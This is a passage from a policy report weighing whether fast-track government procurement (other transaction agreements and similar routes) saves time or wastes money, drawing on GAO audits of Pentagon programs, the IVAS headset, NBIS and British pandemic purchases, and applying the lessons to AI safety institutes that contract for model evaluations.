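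The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, begins with price. On many large standard contracts without real competition, a supplier must hand over cost data and certify that it is accurate, complete and current. If the data are false, the government can reduce the price. OTAs are generally exempt. POGO's *Other Transactions* compares this to buying a car without seeing the sticker price. It adds that most OTA money, especially for research, reimburses the supplier's costs. Without accounting standards or access to the supplier's books, an official has few ways to dispute the bill. Some government auditors had similar worries long before the recent growth in OTAs. In 2000 Donald Mancuso, the Pentagon's deputy inspector general, told Congress that any expansion of the authority to use OTAs should come with protections for the department and taxpayers.

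Toh and Gledhill (2025) update the argument in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*. Toh works at the Brennan Center for Justice and Gledhill at the Stimson Center, both policy institutes. Officials without cost data usually compare prices instead, but Toh and Gledhill doubt that this works for advanced AI, which is new and comes from a handful of firms. They also dispute that the safeguards cause the delay. The vast majority of Pentagon contracts don't require certified cost data, and when one does, the contractor sometimes causes the delay by refusing to supply it. If they are right, an agency would save little time by giving up these safeguards.

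Toh and Gledhill are also concerned about testing. AI firms often disclose little about how they built a system, so a buyer who relies on a firm's own tests may be unable to tell a fixable fault from an idea that doesn't work. They want the Pentagon to keep independent testing and use its contracts to secure access to the necessary data.

The point about price is weaker for a safety institute than for the military. When Toh and Gledhill wrote, the requirement for certified cost data began at $2 million, and bills in both chambers of Congress proposed raising that to $10 million. Commercial products are exempt at any price. Many purchases of AI tests would fall below the threshold or count as commercial, so a standard contract wouldn't produce the cost data either. POGO would also bar any firm that has accepted a standard contract from receiving an OTA, a remedy that fits this market badly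 because it would exclude experienced evaluators after their first standard contract.

The argument about accountability carries over better. Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that under an OTA "the guardrails are whatever the parties negotiate." Even a procedure for settling disputes exists only if the parties wrote one in. Her example is the agreement OpenAI reached with the Pentagon in February 2026, which the two sides negotiated in a few days. OpenAI did not say what kind of agreement it was, and after a public backlash its chief executive announced new limits on surveillance in a social media post. She argues that without the full text, outsiders cannot tell whether such limits are enforceable. In a separate article, Tillipman (2026) concludes that the more serious failure is that the government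 cannot secure enough transparency, audit rights and safeguards when it buys AI through commercial routes.

Flexible agreements also depend on capable officials. The Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, which Tillipman quotes, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." She told WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy risks trading oversight for speed. *Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), a legal commentary, develops the objection. Under the memorandum, a new Barrier Removal Board can waive testing, security authorization and contracting steps. Meanwhile, retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the workforce that would have to use this discretion well. Supporters of OTAs need to answer this objection. NAIAC's labs are a partial answer, but only if somebody staffs them, and NAIAC noted that some rely entirely on volunteers.

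None of these critics writes about safety institutes, but their case may be even stronger there. If the Army overpays for a radio, it still has a working radio, but an evaluation is only useful if people trust it. If an institute chooses an evaluator without competition, on terms that nobody outside can read, and the evaluator also hopes for work from AI developers, then a developer or its critics could dismiss any result they dislike. An OTA can include terms that guard against this, such as disclosure of the evaluator's other clients, but only if the official has the bargaining power to get them.

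Ownership is a harder problem. POGO objects to firms keeping the rights to work that taxpayers funded. An evaluator that keeps control of its test could charge for every new run and stop a second team from checking the scoring. But the best evaluators may turn down an institute that insists on owning the test.

### Staff, money and access

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a science and technology policy think tank, thinks the main problem is inside the government. It cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two models released in 2026 that were much better than earlier ones at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, but weeks later the agency that helps protect the country's critical infrastructure from hackers still had no access to Mythos. IFP argues that no team in the government had the resources to see such developments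 coming and prepare for them.

Evaluation also takes a lot of judgment. IFP describes evaluators who try different software setups to find the one that brings out a model's full abilities, then read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed. This work is hard to specify in a contract because nobody knows in advance which results will look odd. An employee who already has the tools can start when the model arrives and follow up on whatever turns out to matter.

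IFP's budget for a fully equipped CAISSI reflects this, setting contracts and grants at 10 percent of the cost of staff and overhead, and compute at 8 percent. On those proportions, even instant contracting would speed up only a small part of the center's work. But cost is a poor guide to delay, since a biological test might wait months for one outside virologist on a very small contract.

IFP mainly wants Congress to give the center a much larger budget. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to authorize $20 million a year for the center, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

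The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) doubts that a bigger budget would be enough, because CAISI would still have to follow federal hiring and pay rules. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the cap that covers most government workers, and that senior researchers can earn five times the cap or more. FAS therefore proposes a federally funded research and development center, a laboratory that the government pays for and an outside organization runs, such as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages. Such a laboratory can pay more than the civil service and give researchers the freedom to publish, which many in industry lack.

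This way around the hiring rules would itself be slow to buy. The Department of Commerce would have to show that no existing source can meet the need, then choose an organization to run the laboratory. FAS concedes that recent centers took about 18 months to set up. The cybersecurity center that NIST already sponsors took 17 months to get from the first public notice, in April 2013, to the final contract. The proposal makes sense if one slow contract can replace many later ones, since an established laboratory can take on a new task without a new competition. But the government would depend on a single operator, and FAS acknowledges past concerns that agencies renewed such contracts without properly assessing alternatives.

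IFP also expects CAISSI to rely on others for some of its work. Testing for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker can trigger, is still an open research problem, and IFP expects people outside government to do much of that work. It expects other agencies to help build tests that need weapons expertise. So CAISSI would still need some contracts, probably for the work that is hardest to specify.

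Access to models is a separate limit. An institute can hire an evaluator in a week and still have nothing for it to test if the developer refuses to share an unreleased model. This part of the argument applies less to the EU AI Office, which can demand access.

### Where the positions conflict

Mahmood's proposal depends on the contract being the slow step, at least for agencies that buy AI for their own use. NAIAC partly agrees, but it blames habits as well as rules. IFP and FAS attribute the delay to budgets and hiring. Dated records of real purchases could largely settle this if they showed when an agency first had a need, asked for offers, signed the contract, and had both the staff and the model to begin.

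**Does a fast award lead to a fast result?** Tradewind's 30 to 60 days cover only the time to award. NAIAC expects further savings afterward, because an agency that tries a cheap prototype can abandon a bad idea early. Toh and Gledhill expect agencies to lose the time they saved when they discover late that a product doesn't work. Either could happen, depending on whether the buyer tests the prototype properly and is willing to stop. The Pentagon's overall record offers little evidence either way. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Report Finds DOD Lacks Data to Assess Effectiveness*, GAO found that the department lacks the data to tell whether its OTAs are working as intended.

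**Do safeguards survive speed?** POGO and NAIAC are closer on this than they sound. POGO says it supports faster buying, and would keep OTAs if they came with stronger rules on cost data, audits and ownership. NAIAC accepts that OTAs carry risks and wants agencies to document how they use them. But POGO wants Congress to strengthen the protections for everyone, while NAIAC trusts trained officials to choose suitable terms. Where the signed agreements are public, they are the best evidence of whether safeguards survive.

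**Does an AI evaluation resemble a military prototype?** The Army can test one vehicle and then order hundreds more like it, and follow-on awards suit that kind of purchase. IFP based its staffing plan on a similar assumption about AI, that a finished test will run for many years before it needs a major update. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 suggests that tests of general ability, at least, won't last that long. If tests need replacing quickly, a follow-on award pays for new research, and the firm that built the best first version may not be the best one to build later versions. The software that runs the tests and records the results could last much longer than the questions, so an institute might do better to buy the two separately.

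## How much time fast-track mechanisms saved

The Pentagon's fast-track mechanisms have often cut two or three months from the time needed to sign an agreement. There is much less evidence that they got working equipment to troops sooner. Most of the records that include dates come from GAO, which has studied weapons, commercial technology and emergency purchases. None of these purchases was for AI evaluations, but they went through many of the same stages, so they give some idea of which delays a fast-track mechanism removes.

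### Time to award

In its September 2025 review, GAO studied 18 weapon systems that the Pentagon had developed at least partly through prototype OTAs. It drew them from its annual reports on the most expensive weapon programs, and chose three areas where OTAs were common: Army air and missile defense (eight systems), Army long-range missiles and artillery (four), and military space systems (six). The auditors read planning documents and signed agreements, and interviewed officials from each program. GAO warns that its findings may not hold for other systems. The review had no comparison group of similar systems that used only standard contracts, so most claims of time saved rest on officials' estimates of how long standard contracts would have taken.

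Officials' estimates of the time OTAs save are fairly consistent. One official said the Pentagon receives proposals one to two months after requesting them under an OTA, compared with three to six months under a standard contract. Army officials said their internal reviews were at least two months shorter under OTAs. The Space Force expected to spend about five months choosing developers for FORGE, its control system for missile-warning satellites. Officials said oral presentations and a simpler selection process cut that by two to three months. The FAR also allows oral presentations, so some of the saving may have come from how officials ran the selection rather than from the OTA.

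Fast-track mechanisms do not always save time. Award times for the systems in the review ranged from about one month to 16 months, and in an earlier GAO sample of 11 prototype OTAs they ranged from 45 to 370 days. In its own guide, the Pentagon calls it a myth that OTAs are always faster. Negotiating the terms takes time, and an office that keeps its usual selection and approval steps may save none.

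How much time a fast-track mechanism saves depends on how long standard contracts take. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) covers Pentagon contracts and orders worth more than $250,000. In fiscal 2022 the median time from solicitation to signature was 255 days for awards of $50 million or more, up from 185 days in fiscal 2019. For smaller awards it was 29 days. These times are much shorter than the two years that leaders at Veterans Affairs described, but those leaders work in a different department and were probably describing a longer period, since GAO's figures leave out the months an agency spends planning a purchase and writing its requirement.

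The 29-day median is also low because it includes orders under existing contracts. Federal News Network reports that GAO found a median of 21 days for orders, 97 days for standalone contracts and 179 days for indefinite-delivery contracts. So an agency that already has a suitable contract can often place an order faster than it could negotiate an OTA.

The largest set of award times for OTAs comes from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU). The Pentagon created DIU in 2015 to adopt commercial technology quickly, and it chooses firms through commercial solutions openings. It aimed to sign an agreement within 60 to 90 days of receiving a company's proposal. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) covers the 450 prototype agreements that DIU awarded in fiscal years 2016 to 2023. GAO found that 85 percent took longer than 90 days and that the average was about 172 days. DIU officials kept the target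 but called it an ideal they couldn't reach in the near term.

DIU's agreements totaled about $1.7 billion, or roughly $3.8 million each. Standard awards of that size usually take much less time, but many are for familiar goods, while DIU has to compare very different proposals and then negotiate with firms that may never have worked for the government. An institute looking for new ways to test AI would have the same difficulty. DIU's six months may be a more realistic planning estimate than the 30 to 60 days that NAIAC reported for Tradewind.

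Saving a few months matters more for an AI evaluation than for a weapon program. Suppose signing an agreement takes five months and the testing takes six weeks. Signing it three months sooner would nearly halve the total wait, provided the evaluator and the model are both ready. The same saving would barely shorten a ten-year weapon program.

### From award to fielding

Fielding means that troops receive equipment they can use, which is the closest military equivalent of a useful result. Six of the 18 systems had reached that point when GAO finished its review, and it gives dates for five of them:

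| Army system | First prototype OTA | First fielding | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-power microwave weapon | December 2022 | July–September 2024 | 19–21 months |
| Air-defense vehicle (Sgt. Stout) | September 2018 | April–June 2021 | 31–33 months |
| Integrated air and missile defense | November 2019 | April–June 2023 | 41–43 months |
| Laser air-defense system | July 2019 | July–September 2023 | 48–50 months |
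| Mid-range missile system | Fiscal 2020 | Fiscal 2024 | 3–5 years |

These times look short compared with those of the Pentagon's major programs. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the 43 major programs that have delivered a first usable capability took an average of 11 years to do so. But GAO counts from the start of the program, while the times in the table start at the first OTA, which may come later. Also, some of the fielded systems are only prototypes. The Army plans to begin producing the laser system in fiscal 2027 and does not expect to produce the microwave weapon for several years.

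The air-defense vehicle is the best case for OTAs. Senior Army leaders had identified an urgent need, and the Army signed three prototype OTAs in 2018 and 2019. Contracting officials said these let them move faster. The first vehicles reached troops in 2021, but the Army did not equip a full battalion until fiscal 2024, at least five years after the first agreement. The program was also on an accelerated pathway with fewer internal reviews, so the OTAs can't take all the credit. (GAO's main text names the urgent capability pathway and its appendix names the middle tier.)

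The Army's howitzer project also began with an OTA, in July 2019. It aimed to extend the range of the Paladin, an existing self-propelled gun, by replacing its turret and gun tube. Tests showed that the new parts could not withstand repeated firing. The Army stopped the prototyping in December 2022 and canceled the project in 2023. GAO attributes the failure to immature technology, not to the OTA. The Army was then considering buying similar existing guns by the end of fiscal 2027. If it does, it will be choosing a gun eight years after the project began. An early survey of guns on the market might have saved more time than any type of contract could.

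OTAs were supposed to save the most time later, through follow-on awards. Only two of the 18 programs, one of them FORGE, planned to use a follow-on award, and neither had done so by the time of the review. GAO's main text and appendix give different dates for FORGE's first agreements and planned production, but the two are at least 34 months apart whichever dates are used. The two to three months officials saved at the start are less than a tenth of that. By July 2026 FORGE had moved to the software pathway.

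Ten of the other programs had switched to standard contracts or planned to. Officials on one Army missile-defense project gave up on a follow-on award because they still had to develop and test the technology and plan its maintenance. On one project, switching back added up to three months because of the cost data and other requirements of a standard contract. A typical OTA saves about that much time at the start.

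Delays after the prototype can be much longer. DIU had two prototypes of a small underwater drone ready in 2019, but the Navy did not award a production contract for one of them until 2023. DIU officials told GAO that a working prototype may stall because the program office that wants it cannot secure long-term funding.

Another DIU project, Harmonious Rook, looks more like an AI evaluation. It uses commercial data and machine learning to detect deliberate interference with satellite navigation. Officials said in November 2024 that three of its four prototypes were already supplying data to several organizations. A service that delivers information can be useful as a prototype because it doesn't need a factory, and the same should be true of a working AI test.

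### Middle-tier schedules

The middle tier of acquisition, which has a five-year limit, is a larger test of whether fast-track mechanisms save time, because the Pentagon has used it for some of its most expensive programs. In July 2026, GAO concluded that there is growing evidence that these programs are "not delivering fieldable capabilities faster."

Immature technology was the main reason. GAO usually counts a technology as mature at level 7 on a readiness scale, roughly when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the middle tier with technologies below that level, some at level 3 or 4. The pathway was not meant for programs that mainly develop technology, but Pentagon policy doesn't clearly require a program to start with mature technology. Seven of the eight such programs still on the pathway need more development before they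 can field anything.

The middle tier's five-year limit does not guarantee fast delivery. The program to put new engines on the B-52 bomber left the middle tier for the ordinary pathway and now expects to deliver a first capability 14 years after it began, longer than the average major program takes. The F-15EX fighter entered the middle tier with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years, but it might well have done so under the ordinary process too.

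The 2026 results were unsurprising because GAO had found a year earlier that programs were spending their time in the middle tier on immature technology. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Report*, none of the seven former middle-tier programs in that earlier assessment was ready for production or fielding.

AI evaluation has a similar weakness, since a government could quickly contract for a method that still needs work. A deadline might lead the supplier to deliver its report on time, but the measurements could still be unsound.

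### Two emergencies

One of the Pentagon's best-known fast purchases, of mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq and Afghanistan, did not use OTAs. According to *Defense Acquisitions*, GAO testimony to Congress (Sullivan 2009), Marine commanders asked for better-protected vehicles in February 2005. The Marine Corps first responded with more heavily armored versions of its existing trucks, but commanders kept asking. In November 2006, the Marine Corps gave one firm an indefinite-delivery contract without competition, and the first vehicles arrived in February 2007. It then signed the same type of contract with nine firms and ordered test vehicles from each.

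The first units could operate the vehicles by October 2007, about 33 months after the original request. Twenty-one of those months passed before the first award. Delivery began three months after the Marine Corps signed, so a faster kind of contract could have saved little time compared with an earlier decision about what to buy. Safety institutes can also lose months before they agree on which risk to test.

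Sullivan credited the speed after 2006 partly to choices that other programs could copy. The Pentagon kept its requirements simple, accepted only proven technology, used several competing suppliers and installed radios and other equipment itself. He thought most programs would not have two other advantages, nearly unlimited money and a top-priority rating that obliged suppliers to fill these orders first. The Pentagon also saved time by ordering thousands of vehicles before it began testing them in realistic operations, but some designs later needed changes for safety and reliability.

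GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) examined 15 agreements that three departments awarded between February and October 2020, including all seven vaccine OTAs from the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. Officials named quick awards as a major reason for using OTAs. According to a later GAO review, the vaccine OTAs took between 27 days and eight months to award, so some took longer than an average DIU agreement.

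Regulators authorized the first two vaccines for emergency use in December 2020. OTAs were only one of several reasons for the speed. In March 2020 Congress had provided emergency money and removed some approval and reporting requirements for OTAs. Some companies also used methods that didn't depend on OTAs. According to HSToday's summary of another GAO report, they reused data from vaccines built on the same technology, or ran animal studies at the same time as human trials.

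Signed agreements also did not guarantee enough doses. WGCU's *The U.S. Paid Billions To Get Enough COVID Vaccines Last Fall* (August 2021) examined what had gone wrong with the supply.

### Why the cases do not settle the question

None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison. Officials chose the route for each purchase, partly by judging how hard the project would be. Space Force officials thought FORGE suited a follow-on award because it was fairly small and mostly software. Other Pentagon officials told GAO that existing commercial products may be better suited to production OTAs, and complex new weapons to standard contracts. If easier projects get the faster route, they will finish sooner even if the route itself makes no difference.

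The raw figures can also make OTAs look worse than they are, because the Pentagon often uses OTAs for new technology, which takes longer to negotiate and fails more often. That may be why DIU looks slow beside ordinary contracts of the same size. So it's unclear which way the figures are biased overall.

Canceled projects also distort the figures. The howitzer never reached troops, so it has no fielding date and isn't counted in any average time to fielding. A mechanism with a few quick successes and many cancellations would look fast if auditors averaged only the successes.

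Standard contracts also vary so much in how long they take to award that a few quick OTAs are weak evidence of time saved. In 2018 GAO found that 129 contracts related to weapon systems took from less than a month to more than four years to award, with no pattern by contract value. The Air Force started counting when it issued a solicitation, but the other parts of the Pentagon started at different points, so their figures were not comparable.

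Money and senior attention are the hardest causes of speed to separate from the type of contract. Leaders tend to approve a fast route for the purchases they care about most, and those purchases also get funding, staff and quick decisions. The mine-resistant vehicles had all of this under a standard type of contract. A safety institute that adopted the OTA without the same funding, staff and quick decisions would probably save less time.

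The March 2025 memorandum that made OTAs the default on the software pathway may offer a better test, because officials now have less freedom to reserve OTAs for promising projects. Researchers could compare similar software purchases from before and after the change. The comparison would be rough, because the government began rewriting the FAR in the same year, but more informative than further accounts of successful projects.

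### What the Pentagon does not record

The Pentagon doesn't have the records such a test would need. It committed more than $16 billion through prototype OTAs in fiscal 2024, but GAO found that the department does not know how many of its prototypes led directly to production. The department tracks production OTAs, but it has no reliable record linking prototypes to the standard contracts they lead to, and its attempt to count those contracts by hand was mostly wrong.

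Without that connection, nobody can work out what share of prototypes reach production, how long that takes, or whether it is faster than starting with a standard contract. The department also cannot tell a prototype that failed cheaply and early, which may be a good result, from one that worked and then waited years for funding. GAO found in 2024 that Pentagon officials did not regularly review even award times across the department.

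The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) keeps better records than most. It reports that 62 of its 450 prototype agreements, or about 14 percent, had led to production by the end of fiscal 2023. DIU prefers to count only projects with at least one finished prototype, which raises the rate to 51 percent. Neither figure shows whether DIU is doing well, because DIU did not consistently set a target. The Government Accountability Office found that three of DIU's five performance goals had no measurable target or deadline. DIU announced a new strategy in August 2023 and planned to have new measures by February 2024, but it still had none in September 2024.

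William Russell, the GAO director responsible for that review, was more favorable about the unit's earlier work, telling DefenseScoop (2025) that DIU had shown it "can quickly prototype and deliver innovative commercial technologies." Several of its projects support this claim. But the unit now aims to deliver technology at scale, and a few quick prototypes are weak evidence that it can.

GAO recommended in 2025 that the Pentagon track standard production contracts that follow prototype OTAs, and the department agreed. As worded, the recommendation covers only contracts that use the follow-on authority. Ten of the 18 weapon programs were moving to standard contracts without that authority, so the new records could miss the most common route in GAO's sample.

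## Whether fast-track buying wasted money

A government can waste money by paying too much for something that works or by paying for something that doesn't. There is little evidence about prices under OTAs, partly because officials often lack the data to judge them. Failures are better documented, and some were very expensive. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) treats failure as the bigger problem in military buying generally, describing waste less as overpriced parts than as programs that lose billions of dollars and decades of time. Ordinary programs fail like this too, so an expensive failure under an OTA doesn't prove that the OTA caused it.

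### Cost data and prices

Besides certified cost data, a standard contract for a noncommercial product can require the supplier to follow the government's cost accounting standards, which are rules for calculating costs and assigning them to particular jobs. These rules matter when a firm uses the same people and equipment for several customers. Suppose an AI evaluator rents processors for one government test and two private clients, and bills the government for all the processors' idle time. The government would overpay even if every figure on the invoice were accurate. The standards require the firm to divide such costs consistently.

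An OTA includes these protections only if an official negotiates for them. One contracting official who had signed a production OTA told GAO that the government would have gotten a better deal under a standard contract, because the firm would have had to reveal more about its proposed costs. Another said a standard contract makes it easier to bring in the Pentagon's auditors. These are opinions, and GAO does not estimate how much extra the Pentagon paid.

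Cost data would probably be most useful in a follow-on production award, which has no rival offers to compare and usually involves far more money than the prototype.

The terms for ending an agreement can also affect its price. Under a standard contract, the government can stop the work whenever it chooses, but the supplier generally cannot. Some OTAs let the supplier withdraw without the government's consent, which may allow the supplier to demand more money to finish the work.

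Buying through a consortium adds a fee for its manager. In an earlier review, GAO found that the managers it examined kept between 0.7 and 21.3 percent of the value of project awards. A fee at the high end might be worth paying if the manager finds a good evaluator that the agency would have missed, but an agency that already knows whom it wants gets much less for the fee.

### Why programs moved to standard contracts

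Ten of the 18 weapon systems in GAO's 2025 review had moved or planned to move from OTAs to standard contracts for production. Two satellite programs planned to keep using prototype OTAs because they replace their satellites every five years and have no separate production phase. Two others planned follow-on awards, and the rest had no settled plan.

Officials gave several reasons for switching to standard contracts. They wanted the cost data and other protections that come with them. Some Army officials had planned to use OTAs for production until Army leaders told them their projects were too expensive for that. Many of the main suppliers were also established defense firms, such as Raytheon and Lockheed Martin. These firms generally have accounting systems that meet federal rules, so exempting them from those rules does little to attract new suppliers.

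Other reasons had little to do with price. Officials said that their offices were more accepting of standard contracts, which suggests that habit played a part. Some programs could not have used a production OTA because their prototypes still needed work. One part of the Pentagon had turned down requests for production OTAs because it had too few experienced agreements officers.

The ten switches are therefore weak evidence that OTAs waste money, but they suggest that many officials who like OTAs for prototypes want more protection when they buy in large quantities.

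The Pentagon has mostly used production OTAs for software, information systems and commercial products adapted for military use. GAO gives three examples of large production OTAs. One is for a commercial rifle sight from Sig Sauer. The Army had committed $49.4 million to it by April 2025, and GAO reports no problems with it. The other two, for an augmented-reality headset and a background-check system, both had serious problems.

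### The Army's augmented-reality headset

In November 2018 the Army hired Microsoft to turn its commercial HoloLens headset into combat goggles. The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) would combine night vision with digital information laid over the soldier's view. The production agreement was an OTA worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. CRS's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* (2025) dates this agreement to 2018, while MeriTalk dates it to March 2021. The later date fits better because a production OTA has to follow a prototype.

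The Army planned five rounds of testing with soldiers and changed the design of its goggles in response to their surveys. But the Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that program officials never decided how much approval from soldiers would be enough. The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on goggles that soldiers might not want to use. They recommended setting a clear minimum level of approval before the next round of tests and checking that the goggles met it before production.

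The Army disputed the finding. Its acquisition chief told the auditors that existing regulations already covered user acceptance, and the Army called the warning about waste "inflammatory," as FedScoop's *Army’s futuristic IVAS headset could be a waste of $22B* reported. The Army had a point about the $22 billion figure, which assumed that it would spend up to the contract's ceiling. But the lack of a minimum for user acceptance was a real problem, because the Army had signed a production OTA without defining what success with soldiers meant.

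In 2022 the Army bought 5,000 version 1.0 IVAS headsets. Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them* reports that the Pentagon's testing office found soldiers hit fewer targets, and engaged them more slowly, with that version than with their existing equipment. Some soldiers had headaches, eye strain or motion sickness. In 2023 the Army bought another 5,000 headsets, of version 1.1. GAO's 2026 assessment, quoted in Army Times (2026), found that the program never tested version 1.1 under operational conditions.

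The Army says that version 1.2 performed better in low light and was more reliable, but GAO found that it had not adequately fixed the earlier problems with low light and weight. An operational test in April 2025 could have helped settle the matter, but the Army canceled it. The Army also says that version 1.2 cost too much to produce in quantity. It had asked Congress for $255 million to buy 3,162 of these headsets in fiscal 2025, or about $81,000 each. In April 2025, the Army approved the transfer of Microsoft's agreement to Anduril, a defense technology company.

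The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) reports in *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* that the Army does not intend to test, produce or field any version of the headset. Nearly 10,000 headsets will go into storage, although the Army may use some for testing. More than 400 version 1.2 prototypes have been of some use, as stand-ins for the next headset and on patrols at the Mexican border.

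The Army had committed about $1.4 billion by April 2025, and GAO later estimated the program's cost at $1.8 billion. That is less than a tenth of the ceiling, so the Army avoided most of the loss that the inspector general had feared. But it could have lost much less by testing a few hundred headsets against a clear minimum standard before buying thousands.

The OTA's share of the blame is harder to judge. It let the Army move to production without a new competition, but it didn't prevent better testing. An assistant inspector general told Congress in June 2026 that fast-changing requirements had led the program to adopt immature technology. A standard contract wouldn't have prevented that.

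The Army is trying again with Soldier Borne Mission Command. It awarded $159 million to Anduril and $195 million to Rivet, a start-up, to build competing prototypes, and also chose Elbit Systems of America. By August 2026 Rangers had tested Anduril's first headsets, which still belonged to the company. Anduril planned to deliver 170 redesigned prototypes, with testing to begin in early 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). An Anduril executive said the Army could choose a winner for production in fiscal 2028. That fiscal year starts about nine years after the Army hired Microsoft.

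A safety institute could make the same mistake with an AI test. Suppose it pays for a pilot, asks its staff whether the results were useful, and then orders the test for every new model. Unless it decided beforehand what the pilot must show, such as that the test can detect a dangerous ability researchers have deliberately trained into a model, it has no clear point at which to stop.

### The background-investigation system

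The National Background Investigation Services (NBIS) is a computer system for checking people who need security clearances or government jobs. In 2015 hackers stole personnel files on more than 22 million people from the older systems, and the Pentagon began work on a replacement the next year. It signed a prototype OTA in 2018, expecting the system to be fully working in 2019. The system missed that date, but the Pentagon still signed a production OTA in 2021 and had committed $324 million under it by April 2025.

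The delays continued after the production award. The agency in charge promised all the initial functions by the end of fiscal 2023 and planned to shut down the old systems a year later. It missed those targets as well, and paused development in early 2024. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz 2026), GAO's February testimony to Congress, reports that the agency is now moving data to the cloud and updating the old systems' code instead of building an entirely new system.

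The Pentagon spent $2.4 billion between fiscal 2017 and 2024 on developing NBIS and keeping the old systems running, and it expects to spend another $2.2 billion through fiscal 2031. Both figures include the cost of running systems that the government needs, so neither measures waste. The $324 million is a small part of the total, so the OTA can't be blamed for all of it. Still, the change of approach in 2024 probably made some of the earlier work useless, though Czyz does not estimate how much.

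GAO's criticism is mostly about management. In 2023 it found both the schedule and the cost estimate unreliable. By 2025 the agency had produced a reliable cost estimate, but its schedule still did not identify which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late. Program officials replied that such a list would misrepresent the flexible way they develop software. Czyz was not persuaded, noting that the program had a long history of missed dates and had promised a schedule that met GAO's standards.

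As of February 2026, the agency aimed to finish development by the end of fiscal 2027, eight years late, and to retire the old equipment in fiscal 2028. Its acting director promised lawmakers a detailed schedule by March or April 2026, according to MeriTalk.

The delay also slows AI testing, because some outside evaluators need clearances. In early 2025 the fastest 90 percent of new Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days, against a goal of 114. The government hopes NBIS will speed this up by clearing low-risk cases automatically. For now, an institute that signs an evaluator in a month could wait another six months before that evaluator can see classified material.

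### Britain's pandemic purchases

In 2020, the British government bought protective equipment through direct awards rather than anything like an OTA. The law then in force allowed direct awards in cases of extreme urgency. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending, reported in *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) that the health department spent £12.5 billion on 32 billion items between February and July 2020. At 2019 prices, the same items would have cost £2.5 billion.

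That £10 billion difference overstates the waste. Health services around the world were competing for the same masks and gowns, so even a careful buyer would have paid far more than in 2019. A fairer comparison would be with what other countries paid in the same weeks.

The health department's accounts for 2020–21 help separate the two kinds of waste. The department reduced the recorded value of £12.1 billion of equipment by £8.7 billion. About £4.7 billion of the reduction was because market prices had since fallen. The other £4 billion or so was for equipment that was defective, unsuitable for the health service or likely to expire before anyone used it. Some of that £4 billion was the cost of insurance, because the government had deliberately bought a lot when it did not know how long the pandemic would last.

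Officials also had to sort through thousands of offers, many from firms that had never sold medical equipment. They set up a high-priority lane for offers that came through ministers, members of Parliament and senior officials. The NAO's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) found that 47 of the 493 suppliers in this lane (almost 10 percent) won contracts, compared with 104 of 14,892 (0.7 percent) in the ordinary lane. The gap alone does not prove favoritism, since the priority offers may have been larger or more credible on average.

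Two campaign groups, the Good Law Project and EveryDoctor, challenged the lane in court. In January 2022 the High Court ruled that the lane had broken the legal duty to treat suppliers equally, because it gave some offers earlier attention based on who had referred them. But the judge found that the two suppliers whose place in the lane was at issue, PestFix and Ayanda Capital, would very likely have won contracts anyway, so she declined to make a formal declaration against the government.

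The ruling was about fairness and did not measure how much money the lane had wasted. But sorting offers by who sent them is a poor way to find good equipment, and a safety institute with two weeks to find an evaluator will probably do something similar by calling people its staff already know. Choosing from a list of evaluators whose methods the institute has checked in advance would be just as quick.

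### How ordinary purchases compare

Slower programs also waste large sums. In April 2026 the Space Force canceled a new control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years of development and over $7 billion in spending. The Navy wasted $1.84 billion, about as much as the whole headset program cost, modernizing four cruisers that it retired before they deployed. It also ordered six frigates for more than $3.4 billion before their design was complete, and later stopped work on four.

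GAO blames much of this on the way the Pentagon funds its programs. Officials have to secure money years ahead, and then have an incentive to sign large development contracts quickly, before the money goes to another program. By the time a program's problems are obvious, stopping it is expensive. The commercial companies GAO studied review each product at least every six months and save their largest investments until they have a design that works. Some of their products still fail, but the companies try to end those early.

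Supporters of OTAs can fairly argue that prototype agreements make it easier to drop a project. At the Defense Innovation Unit's average price, the 388 prototype agreements that had not led to production by the end of fiscal 2023 cost about $1.5 billion, roughly what the Army had committed to the headset. But the unit spread its money over hundreds of ideas and could drop any one of them at a loss of a few million dollars. Some of the 388 were still under way, and the Pentagon may have learned something useful from others.

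This argument works only if officials stop failing projects. The Army ended its howitzer project at the prototype stage, after the gun failed in testing, but it went on to buy thousands of the headsets. Both projects had started under OTAs, so the type of agreement can't explain the difference.

None of these audits compares what the Pentagon paid for similar products under OTAs and standard contracts. Congress asked for something close to this in a statement accompanying its 2023 spending law, which told the Pentagon to report how successful follow-on production OTAs are compared with standard production contracts. The Pentagon's report for fiscal 2023 identified 48 contracts as standard contracts that had grown out of prototype OTAs, but GAO found that only seven were. Seven contracts for different products would be far too few for a useful comparison.

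The ten weapon systems moving to standard contracts may offer a better comparison. Where a supplier has to provide certified cost data for production, auditors could compare those costs with what it charged for the same parts and labor under the OTA. They would have to allow for design changes and larger orders, but they could check whether the Pentagon had overpaid, as some officials suspected.

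## Competition, supplier lock-in and oversight under fast-track agreements

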